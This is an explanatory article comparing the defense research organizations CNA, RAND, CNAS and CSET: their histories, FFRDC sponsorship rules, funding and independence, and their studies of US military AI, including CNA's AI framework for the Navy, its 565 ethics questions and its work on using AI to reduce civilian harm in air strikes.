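# CNA, RAND, CNAS and CSET in US military AI research

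## What are the four organizations, and why is CNA mistaken for CNAS?

CNA is a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia. It runs the Center for Naval Analyses, which advises the US Navy and Marine Corps. CNA analysts also write about artificial intelligence in the US, Chinese and Russian armed forces. Three other American organizations work on the same subject: RAND, a larger nonprofit; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington; and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University.

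Unlike CNAS and CSET, CNA and RAND each run at least one federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a contractor-run center that has a long-term relationship with a government sponsor and special access to the sponsor's data.

### CNA and the hunt for submarines

In the first half of 1942, German submarines sank more than 400 ships off the Atlantic coast of North America. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017), a history by a CNA staff member, dates the organization to April 1 of that year, when Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported to naval headquarters in Boston to assemble a team of civilian scientists. Captain Wilder Baker, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's new antisubmarine unit, had asked for them.

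Morse's team called its method operations research. CNA still describes the method in much the same way: researchers measure how people use the equipment they already have and work out how they could use it better, where an engineer would try to build better equipment. For the submarine hunters the first problem was search. One of the equations from that period, which CNA still teaches to new analysts, is

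p = 1 − e^(−SRt/A)

Here p is the chance of finding a submarine in a patch of sea of area A. A plane flies at speed S for a time t and can spot a submarine anywhere in a strip of width R, so it sweeps an area of S × R × t. If its path is random, some of that sweep falls on water it has already covered. A plane that has swept an area equal to the whole patch therefore has a 63 percent chance of finding the submarine, and doubling the flying time raises the chance only to about 86 percent.

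Analysts could easily establish a plane's speed and the length of its flight, but not how far away its crew could spot a submarine. The Navy's archive of pilots' reports was too haphazard to provide that figure. Morse wanted to send scientists to the air bases to collect the data themselves. Baker resisted, then relented, and by July five analysts had left for the field. CNA's Field Program, which posts analysts to Navy and Marine Corps commands, dates back to that decision.

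In early 1942, just 2 percent of attacks on U-boats ended in a kill. American depth charges exploded as deep as 75 feet. The analysts calculated that by the time a diving submarine had reached that depth, nobody in the plane could guess which way it had turned. They wanted crews to attack only submarines that were still near the surface, and the Navy banned air attacks on any U-boat that had been under water for more than 30 seconds. The physicist William Shockley, the team's research director, also advised setting the charges to explode at 25 feet. These changes required no new weapon, and according to Boroughs, they raised the planes' kill rate fivefold. Boroughs does not separate the effect of the shallower setting from the effect of the new rule. The British had already set their charges to explode closer to the surface, so the idea was not purely American.

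The group continued after the war under a series of names. Columbia University, MIT, the Franklin Institute, the University of Rochester and the Hudson Institute each hosted it at different times. It became the Center for Naval Analyses in 1962. By then, according to CNA's history page, its work had spread well beyond operations research, and political scientists who studied nuclear strategy and Soviet military planning worked alongside the mathematicians.

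The center became independent in October 1990, when the CNA Corporation, a nonprofit with its own board of trustees, took it over. The Cold War was ending and the Navy expected to have less money for analysis, so Robert Murray, the corporation's president, sought civilian clients. This was now simpler because outside contracts no longer had to pass through the Navy. In 1991 the Federal Aviation Administration hired CNA to study how many flights American airspace could hold. In 1993 CNA gathered its civilian work into the Institute for Public Research, which by 2017 employed about a quarter of CNA's analysts.

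CNA still has those two parts. Its president and chief executive, Katherine McGrady, succeeded Murray around 2015. She is a chemist who deployed with the Marines to Saudi Arabia for the 1991 war against Iraq. CNA said in a 2025 press release that it had a staff of nearly 700.

### RAND, CNAS and CSET

RAND also grew out of wartime science. It began as a research project for the US Army Air Forces inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948, with headquarters in Santa Monica, California. Jason Matheny became its president in 2022. *About NSRD*, RAND's page on its National Security Research Division, cites more than 1,000 researchers and names four FFRDCs. Project AIR FORCE serves the Air Force, the Arroyo Center serves the Army, and a third center serves the Department of Homeland Security. The fourth, the National Defense Research Institute, works for the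 Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff and many other sponsors, including the Navy and the Marine Corps. Because the Navy can also go to RAND, CNA's description of the Center for Naval Analyses as the Navy's only FFRDC means that it is the only one that belongs specifically to the Navy.

CNAS is much younger. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who had both worked on defense policy in the Clinton administration, founded it in 2007 as a nonprofit think tank, and several of its staff soon took jobs under President Obama. Its offices are on Pennsylvania Avenue in Washington, and Richard Fontaine is its chief executive. It is also small, with about fifty employees according to press reports from its early years.

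Georgetown University opened CSET in Washington in 2019, with Matheny as founding director, three years before he moved to RAND. CSET is a research center within the university's School of Foreign Service, not a separate corporation. It is the only one of the four founded specifically to study emerging technology. Its researchers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who often comments on AI regulation, and Jacob Feldgoise, who follows China's efforts to replace American AI chips.

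### How the mix-up happens

CNA is easier to confuse with CNAS than with RAND or CSET because the two short names differ by only one letter. In an all-capitals headline, "CNA's" without its apostrophe becomes "CNAS". The full names, Center for Naval Analyses and Center for a New American Security, are also similar enough that spelling them out doesn't fully prevent confusion. Both organizations study defense, and their offices are a few miles apart.

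For years, CNA's press releases have carried a note to editors about its name. CNA (2022) wrote that "CNA is not an acronym" and asked writers to call it "a research organization in Arlington, VA." An older CNA page had the same note in slightly different words, and the 2025 press release repeated it.

The press office is correct that the parent organization's name doesn't stand for anything, but that doesn't tell readers where the letters come from. They clearly come from the Center for Naval Analyses, which is still the larger part of CNA. The Navy also still uses the letters for the center. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the document behind the center's line in the defense budget, has an entry for "Center For Naval Analyses (CNA)". "CNA" can therefore mean the whole organization or just the center.

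### Experts with two affiliations

Some of the best-known people at CNA have also held posts at CNAS, most visibly among those who study Russia.

Samuel Bendett, who works on Russian drones and military AI, is the clearest case. CNA's *Samuel Bendett* and CNAS's *Samuel Bendett* both list Bendett as an advisor at CNA and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Short notices tend to omit one of the posts. CNAS's *Samuel Bendett on Drones and the Future of War* (2026), which announced a podcast interview in February, gave only the CNAS title.

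Jeffrey Edmonds, a former Russia director at the National Security Council, is also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and a senior analyst at CNA, according to CNAS's *Jeffrey Edmonds*. An archived version of CNA's *Our Experts* lists both Edmonds and Bendett. The introduction to Edmonds's January 2023 public radio appearance, reproduced in CNAS's *From Soledar to Weapons from the UK* (2023), mentioned both employers. CNAS's *Witkoff, Kushner Discuss Ukraine Peace Plans with Putin* (2025), a notice of a CNN interview that December, mentioned only CNAS.

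Michael Kofman was once affiliated with both CNA and CNAS but has since left both. On February 14, 2022, a podcast from CNAS (2022) introduced Kofman as the director of CNA's Russia program and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Kofman moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in 2023, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Michael Kofman*. Two other websites have outdated information. CNAS's *Michael Kofman* marks the CNAS title as "former", but its biography still places Kofman at the Center for Naval Analyses. Lawfare's *Michael Kofman*, a contributor page at a national security publication, still lists Kofman as head of CNA's Russia program.

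People other than Russia specialists have also moved between CNA and CNAS. Ed McGrady, a war game designer, led a research team at CNA until 2017 and joined CNAS as an adjunct in 2020, according to The Org's career profile, *Ed McGrady*.

These double posts make real mistakes hard to catch. If a journalist writes "Samuel Bendett of CNAS", the description is true even if the journalist meant to type "CNA". Two news stories show the problem from either side:

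- In March 2023, after the United States lost an MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, the trade publication C4ISRNET quoted Bendett as an expert at the Center for Naval Analyses. CNAS included the story in the press coverage on its own website, so a visitor to a CNAS page finds a quotation credited to CNA.
- In May 2024 Demarest (2024), in *Simple Drones, Complex Problems*, an article for the news site Axios, credited Bendett to CNAS and to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a third Washington institution, and left CNA out.

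Neither story contains an error. The first gives one true affiliation and the second omits one. There are good reasons to expect writers to confuse CNA with CNAS, but published corrections of an outright swap are hard to find, and the frequency of the mistake is unknown.

### Telling them apart

An author's name is therefore a poor guide to who produced a piece of research, and the document itself is a much better one. *Russian Military Strategy* (Kofman, Fink and colleagues, 2021) is a CNA report, although all three of the Russia specialists worked on it, with Edmonds as a co-author and Bendett as a contributor. It has a CNA copyright line, a document number that begins "DRM-2021-U", and a distribution statement, the official marking that shows who may receive a defense document (in this case anyone). A typical CNAS report, such as Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell's *Countering the Swarm*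 (2025), on defending American forces against drones, has a plain date and the CNAS web address at the front, followed by biographies of its authors. Job titles also help, because Bendett, Edmonds, Kofman and McGrady all had "adjunct" in their CNAS titles, which marks a part-time or outside appointment.

Searching for "CNA" alone also returns unrelated results. Taiwan's Central News Agency and the Singapore broadcaster formerly known as Channel NewsAsia both use the name and cover the Chinese military, so a search for "CNA" and "PLA" (the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) will mix their news stories with reports from the CNA in Arlington. In American military writing, "CNA" can also stand for computer network attack. Outside defense, it can mean an insurance company, the Catholic News Agency or a certified nursing assistant. Adding "Arlington" or "Center for Naval Analyses"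 to the search removes most of these results.

| | CNA | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | CNA (legally CNA Corporation); runs the Center for Naval Analyses | Center for a New American Security |
| Founding year | 1942 as a Navy science group; independent since 1990 | 2007 |
| Web domain | cna.org | cnas.org |
| Legal form | Nonprofit corporation that operates an FFRDC | Nonprofit think tank with no FFRDC |
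| Main payer | US Department of the Navy | No single payer; companies, foundations and governments |
| Typical product | Analysis for a Navy or Marine Corps command, sometimes released as a numbered report | Public policy report or commentary |

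## How does a Navy-sponsored center differ from an independent think tank?

An independent think tank, such as CNAS or CSET, is funded by gifts, grants and contracts, and can study whatever it can raise money for. As the sponsor of the Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy holds the long-term agreement under which CNA runs the center, and it must approve each study. In return, the center's analysts see military data that outsiders rarely see, and the center doesn't have to compete for the Navy's business.

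### From request to release at CNA

The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) sets the rules for all ten of the department's FFRDCs. CNA runs one of the five "study and analysis centers", which provide analysis and advice but do not build or engineer systems.

A Navy-sponsored center depends on a sponsoring agreement, a written agreement between the Navy and the nonprofit that operates the center. The assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition signs CNA's agreement for the Navy. The agreement sets out the center's purpose and areas of expertise. It can last at most five years, a limit that also appears in the FAR, the federal government's purchasing rules. Before renewing it, the Navy must review whether it still needs the center and whether anyone else could do the work equally well.

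If a fleet command wants to know whether an AI tool helps its crews track submarines, it writes a project description that covers the method, the schedule and the data the analysts will need, including any classified data. CNA's analysts can help shape the description. The command must also explain why an FFRDC should do the work rather than an ordinary contractor. It may discuss the idea with RAND too, but it can't give one center's proposal to another without written consent.

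The sponsor then decides whether the project fits the expertise described in the agreement, and must approve it before the work can go on contract. The sponsor also has to fit the project under the staff-year ceiling, the yearly limit that Congress sets on the staff time Defense Department FFRDCs may spend on the department's work. One staff-year is 1,810 paid hours. The Department of Defense's web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* lists a ceiling of 6,053 staff-years, of which the five study and analysis centers share 1,148, an average of about 230 each.

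Sponsors regularly ask for far more work than the ceiling allows. Defense officials cited in a Congressional Research Service report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), said that the limit pushes some work into later years. A command may therefore have to wait even when it has the money to pay for a study. The ceiling doesn't apply to work for other federal agencies, although the sponsor has to approve that work as well.

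The instruction also lets an FFRDC do some research of its own without a request from a command. The sponsor knows about this research but doesn't direct it.

Once a project starts, the analysts have access that funding alone wouldn't get them. Under the instruction, the department is to give FFRDCs as much access as the law and practical limits allow to government data, suppliers' confidential data, staff and bases. The command that asked for the study is supposed to help them get it. CNA's Field Program brings some analysts closer still by posting them to commands. In return, the center must disclose its affairs to its sponsor, can't do commercial work, and normally can't bid against companies for government contracts.

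When the study is finished, the results go to the command and to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's research archive. The archive excludes Top Secret documents and a few other categories, and sending a report there doesn't make it public. Two passages in the instruction concern public release, but neither gives CNA a right to publish. One requires each sponsoring agreement to describe a process for "pre-publication review of work", which the sponsor and the parent organization settle between them. The other commits the department to making the results of federally funded scientific research available "as appropriate".

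Outsiders can read only some of CNA's studies, such as the 2021 report on Russian military strategy, and the government has a say in which ones. Readers therefore cannot tell how typical the published reports are of the rest.

### How CNAS and CSET choose, fund and publish a study

CNAS raises money from individuals, companies, foundations and governments, both for general support and for particular projects. For example, *Center for a New American Security* (2024), published by Carnegie Corporation of New York, records a 24-month grant in June 2024 for a project on US-China competition in emerging technologies. The grant from the foundation, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, covers both research on quantum technology and unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts about military AI.

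CNAS and the foundation can agree on such a project without a sponsor's approval. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the think tank sends a letter for every gift of $250 or more, stating that it accepts the money on condition that it keeps full control over the content. Its publications express their authors' views, and CNAS takes no institutional positions.

CNAS also sometimes works for the government. The Intercept (2021) found that it had received at least $1.1 million from the Pentagon. CNAS is still not an FFRDC, because it has no long-term agreement that entitles it to the Pentagon's data and nobody reserves staff-years for it.

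CSET's *Funding Policy* describes a research agenda that combines requests from policymakers with topics that its own researchers think need more data. CSET doesn't campaign for policies, though its authors may assess which actions would improve security. It calls itself "philanthropically-funded", and most of its money has come from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which has a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. When Open Philanthropy increased its grant to CSET by $42 million, CSET announced that its total funds for 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million.

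Both think tanks can publish without asking the Navy or anyone else in government. But they lack inside access, so they have to work from public documents, data they collect or buy, and whatever officials will tell them.

### RAND does both, and CNA's center is large

RAND's three defense FFRDCs are all study and analysis centers, like CNA's. Gallo lists how much federal money each of the five centers of this type spent on research and development in fiscal 2024:

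| Study and analysis center | Parent organization | Sponsor | Spending, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and Analyses Center | Institute for Defense Analyses | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $234.6 million |
| Center for Naval Analyses | CNA | Navy | $100.0 million |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $71.5 million |
| Project AIR FORCE | RAND | Air Force | $47.8 million |
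| Arroyo Center | RAND | Army | $37.7 million |

CNA's center spent more than any one of RAND's three defense centers and about 64 percent of the $157.0 million that the three spent together. It also spent several times CNAS's whole operating budget, which was $13.6 million in fiscal 2023. These totals cover every subject that the organizations study, and the published figures don't show how much goes to AI.

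RAND's homeland security center spent another $77.6 million. Together its four FFRDCs spent $234.6 million, which equals about 55 percent of RAND's revenue from contracts and grants that year. (By coincidence, the Institute for Defense Analyses' study center spent the same amount.)

The rest of RAND looks more like a think tank, and its donations are growing quickly. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show contributions of $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, almost three times the previous year's $32.7 million. Donors restricted the use of about three quarters of that money. At the end of the year, one donor, whom the statements don't name, owed roughly $35 million, or about 68 percent of all promised gifts not yet paid.

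Philanthropic money pays for some of RAND's AI research, and Open Philanthropy has been one of the funders. According to RAND, the division that runs the National Defense Research Institute also does work for foundations, which falls outside the FFRDC. The same division may therefore produce one AI report that the Pentagon approved in advance and another that a foundation paid for. Readers can check the funding notes in each report.

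RAND still gets less of its income from donations than from contracts and grants, which brought in $426.2 million in fiscal 2025. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the American part of that revenue.

### Three meanings of "independent"

The Department of Defense describes its FFRDCs as independent, and CNAS also describes itself that way. Both descriptions are defensible because "independent" can mean at least three things here: free of commercial conflicts, free of any one dominant funder, or free to publish what it likes. None of the four organizations is fully independent in all three senses.

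FFRDCs have the strictest rules on commercial conflicts. Anyone at the parent organization who can influence findings must normally declare each year any holding above $15,000 in a single company, unless the organization checks for conflicts task by task. The parent organization may take on other work for public bodies and nonprofits, but the sponsor won't normally allow it to work for companies. Under *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the defense purchasing rules (DFARS), an FFRDC can lose its funding if a trustee also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's policy on such conflicts.

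In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the five study and analysis centers and found that all of them had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with the rules. This is good evidence that CNA and RAND guard against pressure from companies. It is weaker evidence that they resist pressure from their sponsors, because the rules aren't designed to catch an analyst who hesitates to tell the Navy that a favorite program doesn't work.

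CNAS is more exposed to corporate funders. The Quincy Institute's March 2026 press release, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, reported that CNAS took $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. Among think tanks that disclose their donors, only the Atlantic Council took more. The $1.42 million is about a tenth of CNAS's fiscal 2023 budget, and the true share may be higher because Quincy counts only the low end of each donation range that a think tank discloses.

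CNAS offers corporate donors benefits through a partnership program with three levels. For $35,000, a company can request two private briefings a year from CNAS experts. For $65,000, it can request four and attend some of the research programs' private roundtables. For $125,000 or more, it can request six and may be able to nominate an executive to the board of advisors. CNAS says this board "actively contributes to the development of the Center's research", though the board has no formal control over CNAS.

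Responsible Statecraft (2021), Quincy's online magazine, criticized a CNAS paper that urged the military to spend tens of billions of dollars on additional B-21 bombers. The paper didn't mention that Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21, was one of CNAS's largest donors. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile in an online database of advocacy groups and donors, lists Northrop Grumman as giving at least $500,000 in fiscal 2020. The paper may have been right about the bomber, but its readers still needed to know about the donations.

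CNAS answers with its independence policy. On its page for supporters, it claims "sole editorial direction and control" over its work, and it generally refuses anonymous gifts and publishes its donors' names every year. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, an earlier Quincy Institute study, gave CNAS four stars out of five for transparency, the same score Quincy gave itself.

Quincy campaigns against what it calls "an overly militarized American foreign policy", and its March 2026 release suggested that contractor and foreign money might explain why so many think tanks supported the war with Iran. The release gave an example of that support from the Atlantic Council but none from CNAS. Quincy also defines Pentagon contractors broadly enough to include IBM and the consulting firm McKinsey. The figures are still credible because they come from the think tanks' own disclosures. They show that CNAS has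 a conflict of interest to manage, but not that the money changed a particular finding. The policy on editorial control doesn't rule out such influence, because an author can soften criticism of a donor without being asked.

CSET's donors include companies with a stake in its subject, such as Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI and the defense contractor Leidos. Most of these gifts are small. Nvidia's is between $2,500 and $14,999, which is unlikely to sway a center with CSET's budget. Staff must declare outside interests in an internal register, and managers can take a staff member off a project or add a disclosure to a report.

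CSET resembles CNA more than CNAS in its reliance on one main funder. It has depended on Open Philanthropy much as the Center for Naval Analyses depends on the Navy. Although a foundation doesn't approve each study in advance, CSET would struggle to replace Open Philanthropy's funding. RAND has many federal clients, but they are all part of one government. CNAS has the widest mix of funders of the four, partly because it accepts corporate gifts that raise doubts about its commercial independence.

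A dominant funder matters more when nobody else can compete for the work. Federal law exempts FFRDCs from the usual competition for contracts, and RAND has run Project AIR FORCE since the 1940s. Every year since 1993, Congress has also barred the Department of Defense from creating new FFRDCs. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of this work was unjustified.

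Competition takes time and money, though. The Department of Energy opened many of its contracts for running laboratories to rival bids and reported in 2009 that, in most cases, the new contractors performed no better overall than the old ones. Each competition took about 18 months of staff time, and a bid cost a contractor between $3 million and $5 million. This suggests that competition alone wouldn't guarantee better analysis, although the comparison may not fully apply to a study center, which has few facilities to hand over.

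Without competition, the quality of the work depends heavily on oversight. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's research office receives the full review of each center, conducted at least every five years, but has no guaranteed access to the performance data that sponsors collect annually. The same office divides the staff-years among the centers, so it can end up deciding how much work each center gets without recent evidence of how well the center does it. GAO recommended that sponsors give the office the data every year. Gallo still listed this change as an option for Congress in May 2026, so the department had probably not made it by then.

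The 2019 and 2022 findings are compatible, because a center can have sound rules against conflicts of interest while the office above it knows too little about the quality of its work. The 2019 finding is a reason not to suspect a hidden corporate interest behind a CNA report on AI, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the Navy has checked the analysis.

CNAS and CSET are clearly freer to publish than CNA. They can publicly criticize a Pentagon program the day they finish a study. CNA may reach the same conclusion with better data but deliver it only to the admiral who asked for it. If the admiral acts on it, the study may do more good than a public report would, but outside experts can't check it for mistakes. RAND's freedom to publish depends on who funds the work. Its FFRDC research goes through the review required by the sponsoring agreement, while its work for foundations isn't covered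 by that agreement.

### When the government withdraws

In 2025 the Department of Defense halted the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, even though the institute runs the largest of the five study and analysis centers. An FFRDC has few ways to make up such a loss. It can't sell its services to companies, so it has to find other government offices that want its analysts and a sponsor that will approve the new tasks. CNA would face the same problem if a major Navy client pulled out, although its civilian research arm gives the parent organization some other income.

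The Defense Department has less leverage over independent think tanks, but it still has some. In 2026 it barred service members from fellowships and certain graduate programs at a list of institutions that included CNAS, starting with the September term. According to InfluenceWatch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the aim was a "more rigorous and relevant education" for military leaders. The measure cuts off a supply of serving officers, who bring a think tank some of the firsthand knowledge that CNA gets through its agreement with the Navy. It doesn't affect CNAS's donations or its right to publish.

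A 2026 review of defense research found no case for closing or merging centers. That is reassuring for CNA and RAND, which operate FFRDCs, but it doesn't protect any particular line of research. The weapons-testing office's analysts, for example, lost their work while the center that employed them stayed open.

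## What does each study about US military AI and civilian harm?

CNA's work on military AI builds on its long presence at naval commands. Its Field Program places analysts for two to three years with commands such as aircraft carrier strike groups and Marine expeditionary forces. The analysts advise commanders and collect data for later studies. According to CNA's *Field Program*, dozens of analysts are deployed at any time, and CNA sends more in a crisis. CNA also gathers data at nearly every major naval exercise, though most of the Operations Evaluation Group's work is classified, according to CNA's *Operations Evaluation Group*.

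Analysts at headquarters can retrieve much of the technical data after an exercise. Harvey Spivack, who directed CNA's research on maritime search, told Lindley that this isn't enough because a system's performance can depend on "how and when people press the button" (*Physics and physicists at the Center for Naval Analyses*, 2013).

If a ship tested software that marks suspicious radar contacts, the log would record when the software marked a contact and when a sailor responded. An analyst in the room might also notice that the sailor was on the phone, or had stopped trusting the software after several false alarms. An outside author would have to learn this from interviews, if the Navy allowed them.

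### CNA's two AI centers

CNA's first AI center, the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence, focused on military operations. Its director, Larry Lewis, also led much of CNA's research on civilian harm. CNA listed seven people on the team, at least three of whom (David Broyles, Diane Vavrichek and Anna Williams) had also worked in the Field Program. Military commands requested some of the center's studies. U.S. Fleet Forces Command, for example, asked whether unmanned systems could make a confrontation between states more likely to escalate.

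CNA's present Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a wider range of clients. Its 2025 overview, *Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describes work for the Space Force on prioritizing AI projects, and language models for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. CNA also builds its own AI models. The center's web page, of the same name, mentions an internal language model called Morse Code and a 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, on the risks and opportunities of using AI in that field.

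RAND may also study naval AI, since its *Navy and Marine Forces Program* covers equipment, personnel and strategy for both services.

### A draft AI framework for the Navy

In 2019 the Department of Defense told each military service to write its own AI plan. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, wanted a single plan for the Navy and Marine Corps. A team from several naval offices outlined one but fell behind, and the team's leader asked CNA to turn the outline into a full draft.

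*An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2019) contains that draft and an account of how CNA wrote it. CNA released this quick-response analysis without its usual review, and the data, analysis and findings are subject to change.

The draft advises the Navy to start with its most serious problems and then ask which of them AI can solve. CNA took this approach in an earlier study of air defense. Its analysts proposed a simple AI application to recognize commercial airliners, so that crews could concentrate on unidentified aircraft. For new investments, the draft favors projects that meet a high-priority need, use existing technology and address a problem unique to the naval services.

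It also discusses at length how people and machines work together. Lewis and Vavrichek cite two disasters in which automation and poor design failed to support human judgment: a Patriot missile battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, and the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They recommend realistic training and demonstrations to help crews learn how far to trust an AI system.

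CNA based the paper on its own earlier reports, its experts and federal policy documents, and ran no new experiments. The paper is better evidence of CNA's role inside the Navy than of what AI can do at sea. One section of the draft still needed text from another naval office.

### Turning ethics into 565 questions

The Department of Defense's five ethical principles call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A contracting officer can't easily test whether a drone is "responsible". In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), Stumborg, Roh and Rosen tried to solve this problem by replacing broad principles with specific questions.

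The CNA team read almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, national AI strategies and papers from groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. It also read about self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that decides on loans. From these it collected 4,641 concerns. The team then removed duplicates, concerns that had nothing to do with autonomy or with law and ethics, and any that nobody could measure or act on. It split some of the remaining items and sorted them all into 13 groups, such as legal accountability, command and control, and testing. Defense experts reviewed the results, and the final list had 565 questions. (The form at the front of the memorandum gives 559.)

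One of the questions is whether a system can recognize symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent, that mark protected people and objects. A requirements writer can turn this into a contract term stating that the system "shall recognize" those symbols. If the manufacturer doesn't meet the requirement, the government can generally refuse to pay. A commander can ask the same question before a mission and, if the answer is no, reduce the risk, accept it or leave the system behind.

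Turning the question into a contract requirement is still difficult, because the writer would need to specify how far away the symbol may be, how much smoke or dust the system must cope with, and how many errors are acceptable. The memorandum doesn't rank the questions, because their importance depends on the mission. The team also didn't treat frequent mentions as a sign of importance. For example, only two of the documents discussed whether a system could recognize surrender, though this could clearly matter a great deal in combat.

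Some defense officials objected to questions that contradicted their organizations' positions. CNA kept the questions because it wanted the list to include concerns from all sides. The memorandum was also meant to show the public how seriously the department takes the ethical use of AI, and its Navy sponsors agreed to release it. The memorandum's praise for the department's commitment therefore deserves more caution than its list of questions.

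The Pentagon also needs staff to put principles into practice. It has had an office to oversee its responsible use of AI since 2022, but Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

### Recent work at CNAS, CSET and RAND

In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin examined the Pentagon's capacity to test AI and autonomous systems. He argued that the department needs to adapt its testing if it wants to field these systems quickly and safely. This is hard partly because, as the CNA memorandum explains, some systems can behave in so many ways that nobody can test every case. The memorandum includes questions for testers to answer.

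CSET researchers Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues studied software that advises commanders. In their short overview, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), they found that it can help commanders understand a situation and decide faster. They also warned about biased data, use of a system outside its intended purpose and excessive trust in automated advice. In its 2019 draft, CNA had raised the problem of trust specifically for naval crews.

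RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, considered how AI could change warfare, including whether it would favor large forces over advanced ones and centralized over decentralized command. One conclusion was that large numbers of cheaper systems could become more valuable. The paper's conclusions come from reasoning about future wars, so they lack the kind of evidence that a field analyst collects during an exercise.

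### Why strikes hit civilians

CNA's research on civilian harm grew out of its work on friendly fire. In 2003 its analysts reconstructed an attack in Iraq in which a pilot had associated information about a threat with the wrong location and hit both friendly troops and civilians. CNA then used the same method to study other incidents that harmed civilians, combining military records with outside reports where it could.

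Many of the causes of civilian harm were mundane. At checkpoints in Iraq, troops sometimes fired on drivers who didn't stop. Some troops had tried to warn drivers with green lasers, but the drivers took green as a signal to go.

CNA found that in about half of the civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken civilians for the enemy. The military had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine target. The difference matters because a more precise weapon may spare people near a target but can't protect people whom the crew has misidentified.

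From 2009, commanders used CNA's findings to change their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. Other changes in the war may have contributed, but a drop in the number of operations can't explain the whole improvement, because the share of operations that harmed civilians also fell where analysts could measure it.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on about 2,000 incidents, including cases from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They looked for causes specific enough for AI to address and proposed four functions to start with:

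| What goes wrong | What AI could do |
|---|---|
| A person or vehicle enters the target area while the crew is concentrating on the target | Monitor the surrounding area and alert the crew |
| Conditions change after planners estimate the danger to civilians | Compare old and new images and point out changes, such as extra vehicles near a building |
| A crew tracking an enemy vehicle starts following a civilian one by mistake | Recognize that the vehicle is not the same |
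| A crew misses a red cross or red crescent | Detect the symbol and alert the crew or its commanders |

These functions would warn people before a strike and leave the decision to them. If AI detected a red cross on a building, for example, people would still have to judge whether the building was legally protected, because fighters might be misusing the symbol. Lewis and Ilachinski thought AI was poorly suited to more open-ended choices, such as whether troops could achieve the same goal without an air strike.

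Most of the evidence is about what causes harm rather than how well the proposed tools work. Australian forces had tested symbol recognition in the field, but Lewis and Ilachinski described their own paper as a first step. They examined a drone strike in Kabul and concluded that several of the proposed functions might have helped. This is encouraging, but it is easier to choose a useful warning when the mistake is already known. In combat, frequent false alarms could lead crews to ignore the system.

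The 2,000 incidents aren't a random sample, either. They come from operations that CNA had the records or the opportunity to study, and militaries overlook some civilian deaths. The sample shows that misidentification is a serious problem, but misidentification's share of incidents could differ in another war. CNA's 2023 summary, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, stated that AI could at least partly address all 12 "pathways to harm" that CNA had identified, but CNA hasn't shown this in combat.

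### RAND's review for Congress

Congress ordered an FFRDC to assess how the Department of Defense handles civilian casualties, and the department chose RAND. The resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), is mainly about what happens after a strike. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, military planners and staff of aid and human rights groups, and analyzed strike data and casualty investigations.

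The RAND team found that the US military was strongly committed to the law of war but had serious weaknesses in how it counted, investigated and responded to civilian harm. Practice varied between regions. Officials sometimes dismissed reports of casualties without adequately consulting outside sources, and people involved in an incident often never saw the investigation's findings. The team recommended better storage of data on civilian harm and a standard way to report incidents, so that troops could learn from them.

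The report also cited an earlier military review, which found that outside sources had reported 58 percent of the civilian casualties that the department identified from 2015 to 2017. This supports the concern that military records alone are incomplete.

RAND did the work with CNA, and Lewis was a co-author, so agreement between the RAND report and CNA's own studies is not fully independent confirmation. RAND finished the research in February 2021 and published it in 2022, after a security review. The report criticized the department that had paid for it, which shows that FFRDCs can publish unwelcome findings when the government allows their release.

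A separate RAND study, *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022), examined the 2017 battle to drive the Islamic State group from the Syrian city. It described widespread destruction despite the use of precision weapons and concluded that the US military could have done more to limit the harm. CNA lists analysis of operational data on Raqqa among its past work.

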